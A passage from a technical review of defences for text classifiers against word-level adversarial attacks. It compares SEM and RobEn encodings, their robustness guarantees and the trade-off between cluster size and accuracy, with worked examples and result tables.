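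Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, compared their own defence with SEM, but they copied SEM's figures from its preprint because the code was not yet public, so the comparison doesn't provide independent evidence. The copied figures show that SEM's AG's News results under PWWS changed between the preprint and the 2021 version, from 67.6% to 80.5% for the CNN, from 85.0% to 86.5% for the LSTM and from 81.1% to 87.5% for the Bi-LSTM. The PWWS results for these networks on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers stayed the same. Wang and Wang also point out that an altered text may still have a harmful encoding after SEM has processed it, as happens when a cross-cluster swap succeeds.

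Yang, Wang and He (2022) report the most extensive later test in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 1,000 texts per dataset and allowed up to eight candidates per word within a distance of 0.5. The table compares their results for SEM with the 2021 results, in percent.

| Dataset | Classifier | PWWS, 2021 | PWWS, 2022 | Genetic, 2021 | Genetic, 2022 |
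|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 71.1 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| IMDB | Bi-LSTM | 76.1 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.3 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 70.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 52.6 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bi-LSTM | 57.2 | 57.0 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 66.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 62.0 |

The largest change is for BERT on IMDB. The attacks appeared to have almost no effect in the 2021 paper, but they lowered accuracy by 15 to 21 points in the 2022 paper. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because a sample of 200 texts gives a margin of error of only about four points at that level of accuracy. New search methods can't explain it either, since the drop appears under PWWS and the genetic algorithm, which both papers used.

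Yang and colleagues attribute their lower figures to their longer candidate lists, and write that the SEM paper used k = 4. Longer lists would give the attacker more chances to cross a cluster boundary. But Wang and colleagues give k = 10 in their 2021 slides, without stating whether this applies to the encoder, the attacks or both. The explanation is plausible if the encoder used ten neighbours and the original attacks used four, but if the attacks also used ten, the lower figures must have another cause.

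Yang and colleagues added two attacks. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) is another population-based search, and the hard label attack (HLA) uses only the classifier's final label, not its scores. PSO was usually the strongest of the four attacks against SEM. It reduced the accuracy of BERT with SEM to 69.2% on IMDB and 61.9% on Yahoo! Answers. HLA reduced it to 75.2% on IMDB.

SEM did worst on Yelp-5, a set of reviews with five possible labels. BERT with SEM fell from a standard accuracy of 63.7% to 36.9% under PSO, and the CNN with SEM fell from 60.1% to 32.4%. Without a defence, both models scored below 1% under PSO. Cross-cluster swaps are probably more damaging with five labels, because replacing "good" with "fair" can easily move a review from one rating to the next, even though it may not turn a positive film review into a negative one.

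The same experiments confirm that SEM adds little to training time. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took BERT 371 minutes on Yahoo! Answers with or without SEM. The LSTM took 16 minutes with SEM and 13 without. Wang and colleagues had reported that SEM makes training slightly faster because it reduces the number of distinct words, but neither model trained faster with SEM in these experiments.

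Yang and colleagues use "substantial" to show how the clusters miss synonyms. The word has more than one meaning and belongs to two groups of synonyms that are related but not interchangeable. SEM has to put it in one cluster, so swaps between "substantial" and its synonyms in the other group change the encoding. Their own defence keeps the words separate and moves synonyms closer together in the classifier's vector space. After training, "substantial" averaged a distance of 0.0004 from one group, 3.85 from the other and 6.69 from an unrelated group, so the classifier could still use the weaker relation, which SEM discards. On IMDB, this defence kept BERT at 80.0% or higher under all four attacks, although it doesn't make the classifier's input identical for any pair of synonyms.

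The attacks in the SEM experiments and in those of Yang and colleagues took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, as the encoder did. Even PWWS did so, although it originally used WordNet. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticizes defences that assume advance knowledge of the attacker's synonyms, because attackers can get candidates in many ways. An attacker who used WordNet against SEM could try synonyms more than 0.5 apart in the counter-fitted space, which the algorithm does not directly link when it forms clusters.

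## Clusters built from a graph of allowed swaps

SEM's clusters depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the words, and the developer has little control over where it splits a chain of synonyms. Robust Encodings (RobEn), by Jones and colleagues, starts from a graph of every change the attacker may make. It then either covers all of those changes or uses a numerical score to decide which ones to leave uncovered. The developer can afterwards calculate exactly how much harm the uncovered changes do. Jones and colleagues write that RobEn extends easily to synonyms, but they built and measured it only for typos, so all the accuracies below are for typos.

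### The graph and its connected components

In the main experiments, the attacker may edit each word once by inserting a lowercase letter, deleting or replacing a character, or swapping two adjacent characters. Each word's first and last characters must stay the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. A text in SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, has about 10^97 variants on average.

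The encoder's vocabulary contains 100,000 frequent English words. Each word is a node in the graph, and an edge joins two words if the same typo could come from either. "At" and "aunt" share an edge because the attacker can turn both into "aut" by adding a "u" to the first or deleting the "n" from the second. If the two words had different representatives, "aut" could match only one of them, and the typo would change the encoding of the other.

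The simplest version of RobEn makes each connected component of this graph a cluster, which covers every allowed change to a vocabulary word.

Most typos are not vocabulary words. The encoder gives each of these the representative of the most frequent vocabulary word that could have produced it. "Aet" could come from "at" or "abet", so it gets the representative of "at". Any string that is neither a vocabulary word nor a typo of one becomes the same placeholder. This leaves a small gap in the defense even with connected components, because the attacker can also misspell rare words outside the vocabulary, and those misspellings may have different encodings.

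For synonyms, the graph would be simpler. Every replacement is itself a word, so each edge would be an allowed swap. The chain from "great" to "mediocre" in the running example is one connected component with three edges.

### Stability and fidelity

Connected components can be too large. "At" and "about" share no typos, but both are linked to the rarer word "abet", so all three are in the same component. If the encoder separated "at" from "about", the classifier could distinguish these two very common words, and only typos of "abet" could change an encoding. To find such splits, Jones and colleagues score each clustering C on two properties.

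The first is *stability*. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w as a share of all words in ordinary text. Let r(w) be the number of different representatives the attacker can reach from w, including the one w already has. Then

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · r(w),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Without the minus sign, this is the average number of representatives that an attacker can reach from a word picked at random from a text. The best possible value is −1, which means that no allowed change to a vocabulary word alters its representative.

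The second is *fidelity*. Each word w gets a vector v(w) as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Let μ(w) be the average of the vectors in w's cluster, weighted by frequency. Then

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

The best possible value is 0, when every word has its own cluster. The weighting reflects what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a representative, the classifier mostly sees it in place of "at" and learns to treat it as "at". This does little harm to sentences with "at" but more to the rare sentences with "abet".

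For two words with frequencies a and b, the formula gives a merging penalty of 2ab/(a + b). If both words have frequency 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. If the first stays at 0.4 and the second has frequency 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.16, and at a second frequency of 0.001 it is about 0.002. The penalty is therefore much smaller for merging a rare word with a common one than for merging two common words.

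A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two properties:

Φ(C) = γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C).

The connected components are the optimal clusters when γ = 0 and only stability counts, while each word gets its own cluster when γ = 1 and only fidelity counts.

### The merging loop

There are far too many possible clusterings of 100,000 words to score them all, so RobEn builds *agglomerative clusters* step by step:

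1. Put every word in its own cluster.
2. For each pair of clusters with at least one edge between them, calculate what Φ would be if they merged.
3. Merge the pair that raises Φ the most. The most frequent word in the new cluster becomes its representative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no merger would raise Φ.

The paper is inconsistent about whether to minimize or maximize Φ. The main text first describes minimizing Φ, then gives a loop that merges clusters as long as Φ increases. In the appendix, the loop merges clusters as long as Φ decreases. Both formulas have a minus sign, so higher values are better and the loop has to maximize Φ. Minimizing it would favor clusterings that are unstable and merge common words.

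The loop never undoes a merger, so it may miss the best clustering. It is also slow, with a running time that Jones and colleagues give as proportional to N²E for N words and E edges. But the loop only merges clusters with an edge between them, so no cluster can extend beyond its connected component. Jones and colleagues' published code therefore computes the components first and then divides the merging between parallel jobs.

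### The four-word chain with frequencies

The running example shows how γ determines the clusters. Suppose "great" and "mediocre" each have frequency 0.4, and "good" and "fair" each have frequency 0.1. The calculation below applies the RobEn formulas to this invented case, which is not from the paper.

If each word is its own cluster, the attacker can reach two representatives from "great" or "mediocre" and three from "good" or "fair". The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.2.

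With the clusters {great, good} and {fair, mediocre}, the attacker can no longer change the representative of "great" or "mediocre". The attacker can still reach both representatives from "good" or "fair", because the swap between these two words crosses clusters. The average number of reachable representatives is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. Each merger lowers fidelity by 2 × 0.4 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16, so the two together lower it by 0.32.

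With all four words in one cluster, the average is 1. The penalty for a larger cluster is R − S/R, where R is the total frequency of its words and S is the sum of their squared frequencies. Here R is 1, so the penalty is 1 − (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16) = 0.66.

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 + 2.2γ |
| {great, good}, {fair, mediocre} | −1.2 | −0.32 | −1.2 + 0.88γ |
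| {great, good, fair, mediocre} | −1 | −0.66 | −1 + 0.34γ |

Merging two clusters into one improves stability by 0.2 and reduces fidelity by 0.34. This raises Φ if 0.2(1 − γ) is greater than 0.34γ, which means γ must be below 0.2/0.54, or about 0.37. Going from separate words to two clusters improves stability by 1 and reduces fidelity by 0.32, which raises Φ if γ is below 1/1.32, or about 0.76. One cluster is best when γ is below 0.37, two clusters are best between 0.37 and 0.76, and separate words are best above 0.76. None of the other twelve ways to group the four words beats the best of these three at any γ.

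At γ = 0.5, the merging loop starts with Φ = −1.1. Merging "great" with "good" would raise Φ to −0.93, as would merging "fair" with "mediocre", but merging "good" with "fair" would raise it only to −1.05. The loop makes the two better merges in turn, which brings Φ to −0.76. Joining the two resulting clusters would lower Φ to −0.83, so the loop stops. At γ = 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues chose for typos, joining them would raise Φ from −0.94 to −0.90, so all four words would end up in one cluster.

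The frequencies matter as much as γ. If "good" and "fair" had frequency 0.4 each and the outer two words had 0.1 each, a single cluster would stay best up to about γ = 0.70. The uncovered swap between "good" and "fair" would then affect four times as many words in ordinary text.

With the original frequencies, SEM would visit "great" and "mediocre" first and produce the same two pairs. Wang and colleagues control the size of SEM's clusters through the distance limit and the number of neighbours, but these settings also determine which words count as synonyms. In RobEn, the allowed swaps are fixed before clustering, and γ only affects how many of them the clusters cover.

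### Checking every reachable encoding

When some swaps cross clusters, the developer can still check whether a test text is robust by listing all its reachable encodings and running the classifier on each one. The text counts as robust only if every answer is correct.

For example, the clusters might be {great, good} and {fair, mediocre}, with "great" and "mediocre" as representatives. In the phrase "a good film with a fair ending", the attacker can put three words in place of "good" (including "good" itself) and three in place of "fair", which makes nine phrases. Each position has only two reachable representatives, so the nine phrases have four encodings, and four runs of the classifier cover them all. For "a great film with a mediocre ending", there are four phrases but only one encoding, so one run is enough.

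This check gives the exact robust accuracy. The list includes the encoding of every allowed variant, and it has no extra encodings because the attacker chooses each position's word independently. If the rules made one swap depend on another, as in the original genetic attack, the list could contain encodings that no allowed text produces. The check would then be too strict and give only a lower limit on robust accuracy.

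The same method works if the attacker may change only a limited number of words. The attacker needs to change one word for each position where the new encoding differs from the original, so with a limit of b words, the developer checks only the encodings that differ at b positions or fewer. For a review with 20 exposed words and two reachable representatives for each, this reduces the number of encodings from about a million to 211 if the attacker may change two words, and to 6,196 if the attacker may change four.

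Jones and colleagues point out that the methods available in 2020 for computing certificates could not use a limit on how many words the attacker may change. In their own tests, an attacker who could change only four words reduced accuracy on each dataset as much as one who could change every word.

The list of encodings can still become too long. Jones and colleagues count the few texts with more than 10,000 encodings as successful attacks, so their robust accuracy may be slightly too low but never too high. A developer can also save time by stopping at the first wrong answer, which proves that the text isn't robust.

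Synonym swaps in long texts would be harder to check. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) estimated the number of variants under a strict synonym attack that filters out unsuitable words and changes at most 10% of a text. SST-2 texts have about 28 variants on average, so a developer could test them all without an encoder, but IMDB reviews have about 2 × 10^64. An average IMDB review contains 97 replaceable words. If each exposed word has two reachable representatives, at most 13 of the 97 can be exposed without the list exceeding 10,000 encodings. The 10% limit doesn't help, because it still allows 25 changes in an average review.

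For a review above the cut-off, the developer could search some of the encodings for a harmful one instead of counting the review as a failure, but this would give only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Results against typos

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks are to judge whether a review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). They used the same encoder for all six tasks, choosing the γ that gave the best robust accuracy on separate SST-2 data. For each task, they fine-tuned BERT on encoded text.

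They compared RobEn with plain BERT and with a typo corrector, a network that tries to restore the intended words before BERT receives the text. They couldn't enumerate all variants for these two systems, so they attacked with a beam search, which adds typos one word at a time and keeps the five most damaging texts at each step. The table gives accuracy under this attack for the two systems and exact robust accuracy for RobEn, in percent. The last two columns give the share of test texts with only one reachable encoding.

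| Task | BERT, under attack | Typo corrector, under attack | Connected components, robust | Agglomerative, robust | One encoding, connected components | One encoding, agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.7 | 53.2 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 86.9 | 65.6 |
| MRPC | 10.0 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 50.0 |
| QQP | 17.4 | 52.0 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 62.7 |
| MNLI | 0.7 | 23.0 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 45.3 | 35.4 |
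| QNLI | 0.7 | 32.3 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 54.6 | 36.6 |
| RTE | 1.8 | 21.3 | 46.6 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 25.2 |
| Average | 6.6 | 35.3 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 61.9 | 45.9 |

The typo corrector's 35.3% accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because it comes from a weak search that tries only a few typos per word. RobEn's 71.3% is guaranteed against every allowed combination of typos, so the true difference is at least 36 points. Training BERT on randomly misspelled copies of the data worked even less well than the corrector, with 12.2% accuracy under attack.

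The same beam search reduced the average accuracy of BERT with agglomerative clusters to 73.4%, while the exact check gave 71.3%. The search therefore missed a harmful combination of typos in about 2% of the test texts.

Most of RobEn's remaining errors occur even without an attack, since BERT with agglomerative clusters averages 76.1% on unaltered text. Its robust accuracy of 49.8% on RTE is of no practical use, because the task has two possible answers and always giving the more common one would score at least 50% under any attack.

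Agglomerative clusters did better than connected components on every task except QQP, although they leave more texts with several reachable encodings. Such a text can still be robust, because the classifier may label all of its reachable encodings correctly. On SST-2, 65.6% of the texts have only one reachable encoding but 80.7% are robust, so at least 15% are robust even though the attacker can change their encoding. Without the exact check, the developer could not have counted these texts as safe.

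SST-2 has the highest share of texts with one encoding, probably because its texts are single sentences and the other tasks use pairs. Longer texts are more likely to contain an exposed word. If 98% of all words are fully covered and the exposed ones are spread at random, a 20-word sentence has a 67% chance of containing no exposed word, while a 242-word film review, the average length Ivgi and Berant give for IMDB, has less than a 1% chance.

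#### When the attacker reorders letters

When the attacker may only reorder the inner letters of a word, the attack doesn't reduce RobEn's accuracy. With connected components, BERT's standard and robust accuracy are both 81.4%. The attacker can swap any two words that have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same inner letters in any order, such as "trial" and "trail". No cluster therefore contains two words linked only by a chain of swaps, like the one from "at" through "abet" to "about".

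The encoder can also compute these three features for words outside the vocabulary, which closes the small gap in protection against ordinary typos that connected components leave. Synonyms have no comparable feature that a program could compute from the word alone, and they do form chains.

#### Tests by other researchers

Two other groups have tested the agglomerative clusters. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues trained BERT on them for SST-2 and attacked it with Charmer, a search that repeatedly makes the most damaging single-character change. They began with rules close to those in the RobEn experiments. The attacker could use only lowercase English letters and could not change very short words or a word's first or last character. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of the texts.

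They next removed one rule at a time. Charmer's success rate rose to 71.72% when it could change last characters, to 88.93% when it could change first characters and to 98.09% when it could use characters other than lowercase English letters. Allowing it to change the same word twice raised the rate only to 5.46%. Without any of the rules, it succeeded every time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that such defences give a false sense of robustness. The results don't contradict the guarantee, because the harmful typos were outside the graph from which the clusters were built, but they show that the protection can fail completely when an attacker makes a change the developer did not include.

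Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, measured how RobEn changes a text. They made ten increasingly noisy copies of each GLUE text and encoded them along with the original. On average, these eleven texts had fewer than two different encodings, so RobEn removed most of the noise. But only 67.8% of the encoded words matched the words of the original text, the lowest share of the four methods they measured. In a sentence about a television host who had a minor heart attack, RobEn changed "host" to "heart" and "minor" to "mother".

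Such substitutions result from clusters based on spelling, where chains of typos connect similar-looking words with unrelated meanings. Synonym clusters would replace words with more closely related ones, although their chains can also lead far from the original meaning. Nguyen and Chen's measure would not reflect this difference, since it counts every replaced word as a loss, even one replaced by a perfect synonym.

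### What a synonym version would involve

No published experiment appears to have tested RobEn on synonyms. The code from Jones and colleagues offers two kinds of clusters, one for single-edit typos and one for reordered letters. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020), a doctoral thesis by a co-author of the RobEn paper, uses robust encodings for typos and certified training for word substitutions. SEM is the most similar method tested on synonyms, but it builds its clusters without a stability or fidelity score.

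A developer could build the graph from existing substitution sets, such as those of Jia and colleagues. One huge connected component would then contain both "good" and "bad", along with other words that decide whether a review is positive. Merging all of these words would make connected components unusable for judging sentiment. For typos, connected components averaged only 1.3 points less robust accuracy than agglomerative clusters. Words that share a typo are mostly unrelated, so merging them removes fairly random information. How useful a synonym version is would therefore depend almost entirely on how well the merging loop splits the huge component.

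The value γ = 0.3 used for typos might not suit synonyms. A clustering's fidelity term cannot exceed 1, but a word with eight neighbours can reach up to nine representatives. The more neighbours the words have, the more stability dominates Φ at a given γ, and the more the loop merges. The developer would have to choose γ again by measuring robust accuracy on separate data. The merging would also take longer, because one huge component is harder to split across parallel jobs than many small ones.

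The fidelity formula might also need to change, because it treats all pairs of words as equally different. Merging "great" with "mediocre" reduces fidelity as much as merging "great" with an equally common close synonym. Jones and colleagues mention that word vectors could replace the vectors of zeros and ones, which they used in order to avoid extra assumptions. In the four-word example, a developer could use each word's position on the line as its vector. The two pairs would then lose 0.03 in fidelity instead of 0.32, because the words in each pair are close together, while the single cluster would lose 0.30. By the same calculation as before, the two pairs would be the best choice for every γ between about 0.43 and 0.98, a wider range than before. The score would then favour merging close synonyms while keeping "great" and "mediocre" apart. The swap between "good" and "fair" would remain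 uncovered, and the developer would have to check both encodings of any text that contains either word.

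## How cluster size trades accuracy against coverage

Larger clusters cover more of the attacker's swaps, but they also give more texts the same encoding, so the classifier can't distinguish them. How much this reduces accuracy depends on whether those texts have the same correct label. Whether it also improves robustness depends on the attacker's rules, especially whether the attacker may replace the same word more than once.

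### The best accuracy left after merging

A classifier behind an encoder must give one label to all texts with the same encoding. In the 2020 preprint on normalize-and-predict, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of SEM, derive the best accuracy that any such classifier can reach. Let μ(x) be the probability that a random text is x, and p(l | x) the probability that l is the correct label for x. For each group C of texts with the same encoding, the best choice is the label that is most often correct in that group. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

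Σ_C max_l Σ_{x in C} μ(x) · p(l | x).

The preprint mistakenly defines the last term as the probability that the label is not l. The formula works only if the term is the probability that the label is l.

Suppose every text in the running example is a one-word review. "Great" and "good" are positive, "fair" and "mediocre" are negative, and the four words make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the texts. With the clusters {great, good} and {fair, mediocre}, each cluster has a single correct label, so the best accuracy is 100%. With all four words in one cluster, the best accuracy is 50%, because half the texts are positive and half are negative.

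Wang and colleagues also calculate how allowing one more change affects the best possible accuracy. If the encoder has to cover every allowed change, a new one may force it to merge two groups that were separate. The best accuracy stays the same if the groups have a most likely label in common, and otherwise it falls. With two labels, a group's margin is the share of all texts that are in the group and have its more common label, minus the share that are in the group and have the other label. Merging a mostly positive group with a mostly negative one lowers the best accuracy by the smaller of their margins.

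In the example, if the attacker may swap only "great" with "good" and "fair" with "mediocre", the encoder has two groups with margins of 0.5. If the attacker may also swap "good" with "fair", the encoder has to merge the groups, which loses 0.5. If "good" and "fair" were the only words the attacker could swap, the encoder would merge just those two and lose 0.1. The loss from covering a swap therefore depends on all the words already connected to the two being swapped.

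This formula describes an ideal classifier that uses the exact probabilities. For a real classifier, merging can even make the task easier. The preprint gives an example with five yes-or-no features, two of them interchangeable. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature and compares the sum with a threshold. No linear classifier can label every input in the example correctly using the original features, but one can after the encoder merges the two interchangeable features.

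The formula is also of little use for long texts, because it counts a loss only when two whole texts have the same encoding but different labels. Two 200-word film reviews will almost never have the same encoding, even after heavy merging, so the formula would give a best accuracy close to 100% on a test set of such reviews. Classifiers lose accuracy in experiments mainly because they have to learn from individual words and phrases, and merging makes some of these less informative.

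### When merging also costs robust accuracy

In the version published in 2022, Wang and colleagues distinguish three patterns by the inputs' labels and the directions in which the attacker can change the inputs.

- **Same label.** The attacker can change one input into another with the same most likely label. Merging them costs nothing.
- **Two-way conflict.** The attacker can change two inputs into each other, and their labels differ. Merging them costs standard accuracy on one of the two. It costs no robust accuracy, because no classifier could have been robustly correct on both.
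- **One-way conflict.** The attacker can change one input into either of two others, which have different labels, but can't change those two into anything. Merging all three can cost robust accuracy as well.

A change that preserves meaning can alter the most likely label. Wang and colleagues give an example from malware detection, where a program can call either an open-source function or a secured version that does the same job. Most malware authors use the open-source one because it is convenient, so knowing which function a program calls helps a detector identify malware until attackers switch.

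The preprint quantifies the one-way conflict. The input that the attacker can change makes up 2% of the data, and the other two make up 49% each. A classifier that labels the two common inputs correctly has a robust accuracy of 98%. Merging all three reduces this to 49%, or to 51% if the rare input has the same label as one of the common ones. Synonym lists with a maximum length contain such one-way swaps, although the words that the swaps lead to usually have other neighbours too.

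When an attacker's changes are two-way, two inputs belong to the same group if the attacker can turn each into the other through any number of changes. Wang and colleagues prove in general that an encoder that merges every such group doesn't lower the highest robust accuracy a classifier can reach.

The proof starts from a classifier that has the highest possible robust accuracy without an encoder. Suppose it gives different labels to two members of one group. An attacker who starts anywhere in the group can reach both labels, so the classifier isn't robustly correct on any member. The same is true of any outside input that the attacker can change into a member. Giving the whole group one of the labels already used there therefore can't make any robustly correct input incorrect. Repeating this step for every such group leaves each group with a single label, and a classifier that receives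 the encoder's output can reproduce the result.

The preprint's normalizer ignores the direction of the attacker's changes. It covers all of them but loses robust accuracy in one-way conflicts. The 2022 version merges only inputs that the attacker can change into each other, which avoids this loss but leaves one-way changes uncovered.

### One swap per word or many

The theorem assumes the attacker can keep changing the same input, but most synonym attacks follow Jia and colleagues' stricter rule, which allows one replacement per original word. *S-GBT* still uses this rule in 2026.

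Under this rule the proof no longer works. An attacker can replace "great" with "good" or "good" with "great", but can reach "fair" from "good" and not from "great". A classifier that labels "good" and "fair" differently therefore fails on "good" but can still be robustly correct on "great".

The table shows the result for the one-word reviews. In the first two rows, the classifier labels every unaltered review correctly. In the last row, it has to give all four words the same label.

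| Clusters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, one swap per word | Robust accuracy, repeated swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| {great, good}, {fair, mediocre} | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| {great, good, fair, mediocre} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against single swaps, the two smaller clusters are better on both measures, even though they don't cover the swap between "good" and "fair". The attacker can use that swap only on the 20% of reviews that say "good" or "fair", while covering it makes the classifier wrong on half of all reviews.

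No classifier can exceed 0.8 here, with or without an encoder. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to find this limit for two labels. The method connects two inputs with different labels if the attacker can turn both into the same input, because no classifier can be robustly correct on both. "Great" and "fair" are connected because both can become "good", and "good" and "mediocre" are connected because both can become "fair". The classifier must fail on at least one word in each pair, and the rarer word in each pair makes up 0.1 of the texts, so it can be robustly correct on at most 0.8 of them.

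With more than two labels, looking at pairs of inputs isn't enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, describe three inputs with different labels, where each pair shares a variant but no variant is shared by all three. If the three inputs are equally common, a classifier with fixed answers is robustly correct on only one of them. A classifier that chooses randomly between the two possible labels for each shared variant is right half the time on each input. A fixed encoder followed by a fixed classifier can therefore fall short of the best possible result, for instance on reviews with five possible ratings.

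If the middle words, "good" and "fair", each make up a share m of the reviews, and positive and negative reviews stay equally common, the two clusters give a robust accuracy of 1 − 2m. A single cluster still gives 0.5, so it is the better choice once m exceeds 0.25.

The theorem holds against repeated swaps, and the best possible result is 0.5, which the single cluster achieves. Two successive swaps per word are enough to impose this limit, because "great" can then become "fair" through "good", and every positive review shares a variant with every negative one.

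An attacker who turns "great" into "fair" or "mediocre" has changed what the review says, and few developers would want a classifier to ignore that change. In the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues, repeated swaps connect all the words in a huge component that contains both "good" and "terrible". Merging these words doesn't reduce robust accuracy against an attacker with unlimited swaps, but only because such an attacker can already remove almost all the information a sentiment classifier could use. Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 have no neighbours and would be unchanged by covering every swap, so most of the loss of accuracy on unaltered text comes from the huge component.

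The theorem fits program code better, because a programmer can rewrite a "for" loop as a "while" loop and back again any number of times without changing what the program does. Wang and colleagues tested normalize-and-predict on identifying which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ file. An LSTM without a defence was right on 88.4% of unaltered files and 21.1% of files under attack. With normalization, it was right on 78.7% of unaltered files and 71.2% of files altered by an attacker who took the normalizer into account. With adversarial training, it scored 76.7% on unaltered files and 30.8% under attack.

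Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.2% because the normalizer uses a fast approximate method that doesn't always find the same normal form for equivalent programs. It also handles only 35 of the attack's 42 types of rewriting. When the attacker could use the other seven, accuracy fell to 49.9%.

### SEM with larger and smaller clusters

Wang and colleagues, who developed SEM, varied its distance limit δ and number of neighbours k on IMDB, using the same four classifiers as in their main tests. They first tried values of δ from 0 to 1.2 with k fixed at 10, then values of k from 5 to 15 with δ fixed at 0.5.

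Standard accuracy fell slightly as δ or the number of neighbours, k, increased. Accuracy under attack was lowest without an encoder (δ = 0), except for BERT under two of the attacks, where it was lowest at δ = 0.1. From there it rose quickly, peaked at δ = 0.5 and then declined. As k increased, accuracy under attack for the CNN and the two recurrent networks peaked at k = 10, then fell slowly and levelled off. Changing k made little difference to BERT.

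The attacker's synonym lists can't have shrunk along with the encoder's. If they had, the attacker would have had no synonyms at δ = 0, and accuracy under attack would have been highest there. So at small values of δ, the encoder missed many of the swaps the attacker could make.

The SEM paper attributes the decline above 0.5 to clusters that contain words with different meanings. This probably explains part of it, but standard accuracy fell only slightly over the same range. The greedy algorithm may be another cause, because it can miss a swap at a larger distance limit that it covers at a smaller one. For example, four words A, B, C and D might lie on a line at 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5, with an attacker allowed to swap words less than 0.5 apart. The algorithm visits A and D first.

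- With δ = 0.5, A has no neighbours and stays alone. D gives its representative to C, and B later takes it from C. The clusters are {A} and {B, C, D}, which cover both of the attacker's swaps.
- With δ = 0.8, A gives its representative to B before D gives its own to C. The clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, and the swap between B and C now changes the encoding.

At the chosen settings, SEM lowered standard accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across the four classifiers and three datasets. The loss is small partly because SEM doesn't cover every swap, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would fall with complete coverage.

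### RobEn from complete to partial coverage

Jones and colleagues varied RobEn's setting γ on SST-2 under typo attacks. At γ = 0, where the clusters are connected components, standard and robust accuracy were almost equal. As γ rose and the clusters became smaller, standard accuracy increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell, and the gap between them widened.

Robust accuracy is standard accuracy minus the share of texts that the system labels correctly as written but not under every allowed change. Splitting the largest clusters first restores distinctions between common words and exposes few texts to attack, so standard accuracy grows faster than that share. Later splits restore less useful distinctions and expose common words, so the share grows faster than standard accuracy. Merging words into larger clusters reverses these effects, so robust accuracy rises and then falls as clusters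 grow.

Averaged over the six GLUE tasks, agglomerative clusters raised standard accuracy by 3.4 points compared with connected components but widened the gap between standard and robust accuracy by 2.1, so robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points. On QQP, standard accuracy rose by only 0.8 points and the gap widened by 1.6, so robust accuracy fell. Jones and colleagues chose γ using SST-2 alone, so a different value might have suited QQP better.

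The next table gives standard accuracy for each task, in percent, and the loss compared with plain BERT, in points.

| Task | BERT | Agglomerative clusters | Loss | Connected components | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 10.7 | 80.6 | 13.2 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 83.8 | 3.9 | 79.9 | 7.8 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 85.0 | 6.3 | 84.2 | 7.1 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 69.1 | 15.5 | 65.7 | 18.9 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 76.6 | 12.0 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
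| RTE | 71.1 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 52.7 | 18.4 |
| Average | 86.2 | 76.1 | 10.1 | 72.7 | 13.5 |

The same encoder reduced accuracy four times as much on MNLI as on MRPC. Accuracy fell more on MNLI and RTE than on the two paraphrase recognition tasks, MRPC and QQP. MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, which often depends on a single word.

Complete coverage doesn't always reduce accuracy much. When the attacker could only reorder the inner letters of words, connected components covered every change and lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. The loss was zero on MRPC, 0.6 points on SST-2 and 9.7 on RTE. This attack links far fewer words than ordinary typos do, so the encoder merges fewer words. For comparison, certified training with IBP lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN by about eight points on IMDB.

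### How much nuance a classifier needs

Merging synonyms might erase subtle distinctions, and words that are synonyms in one sentence may not be in another. Wang and colleagues, who developed SEM, respond to this concern with an experiment on AG's News. They replaced a random 10% of the words in the test articles with arbitrary words from the dictionary and gave the altered articles to an ordinary CNN. Its accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, and they conclude that the concern doesn't significantly affect SEM.

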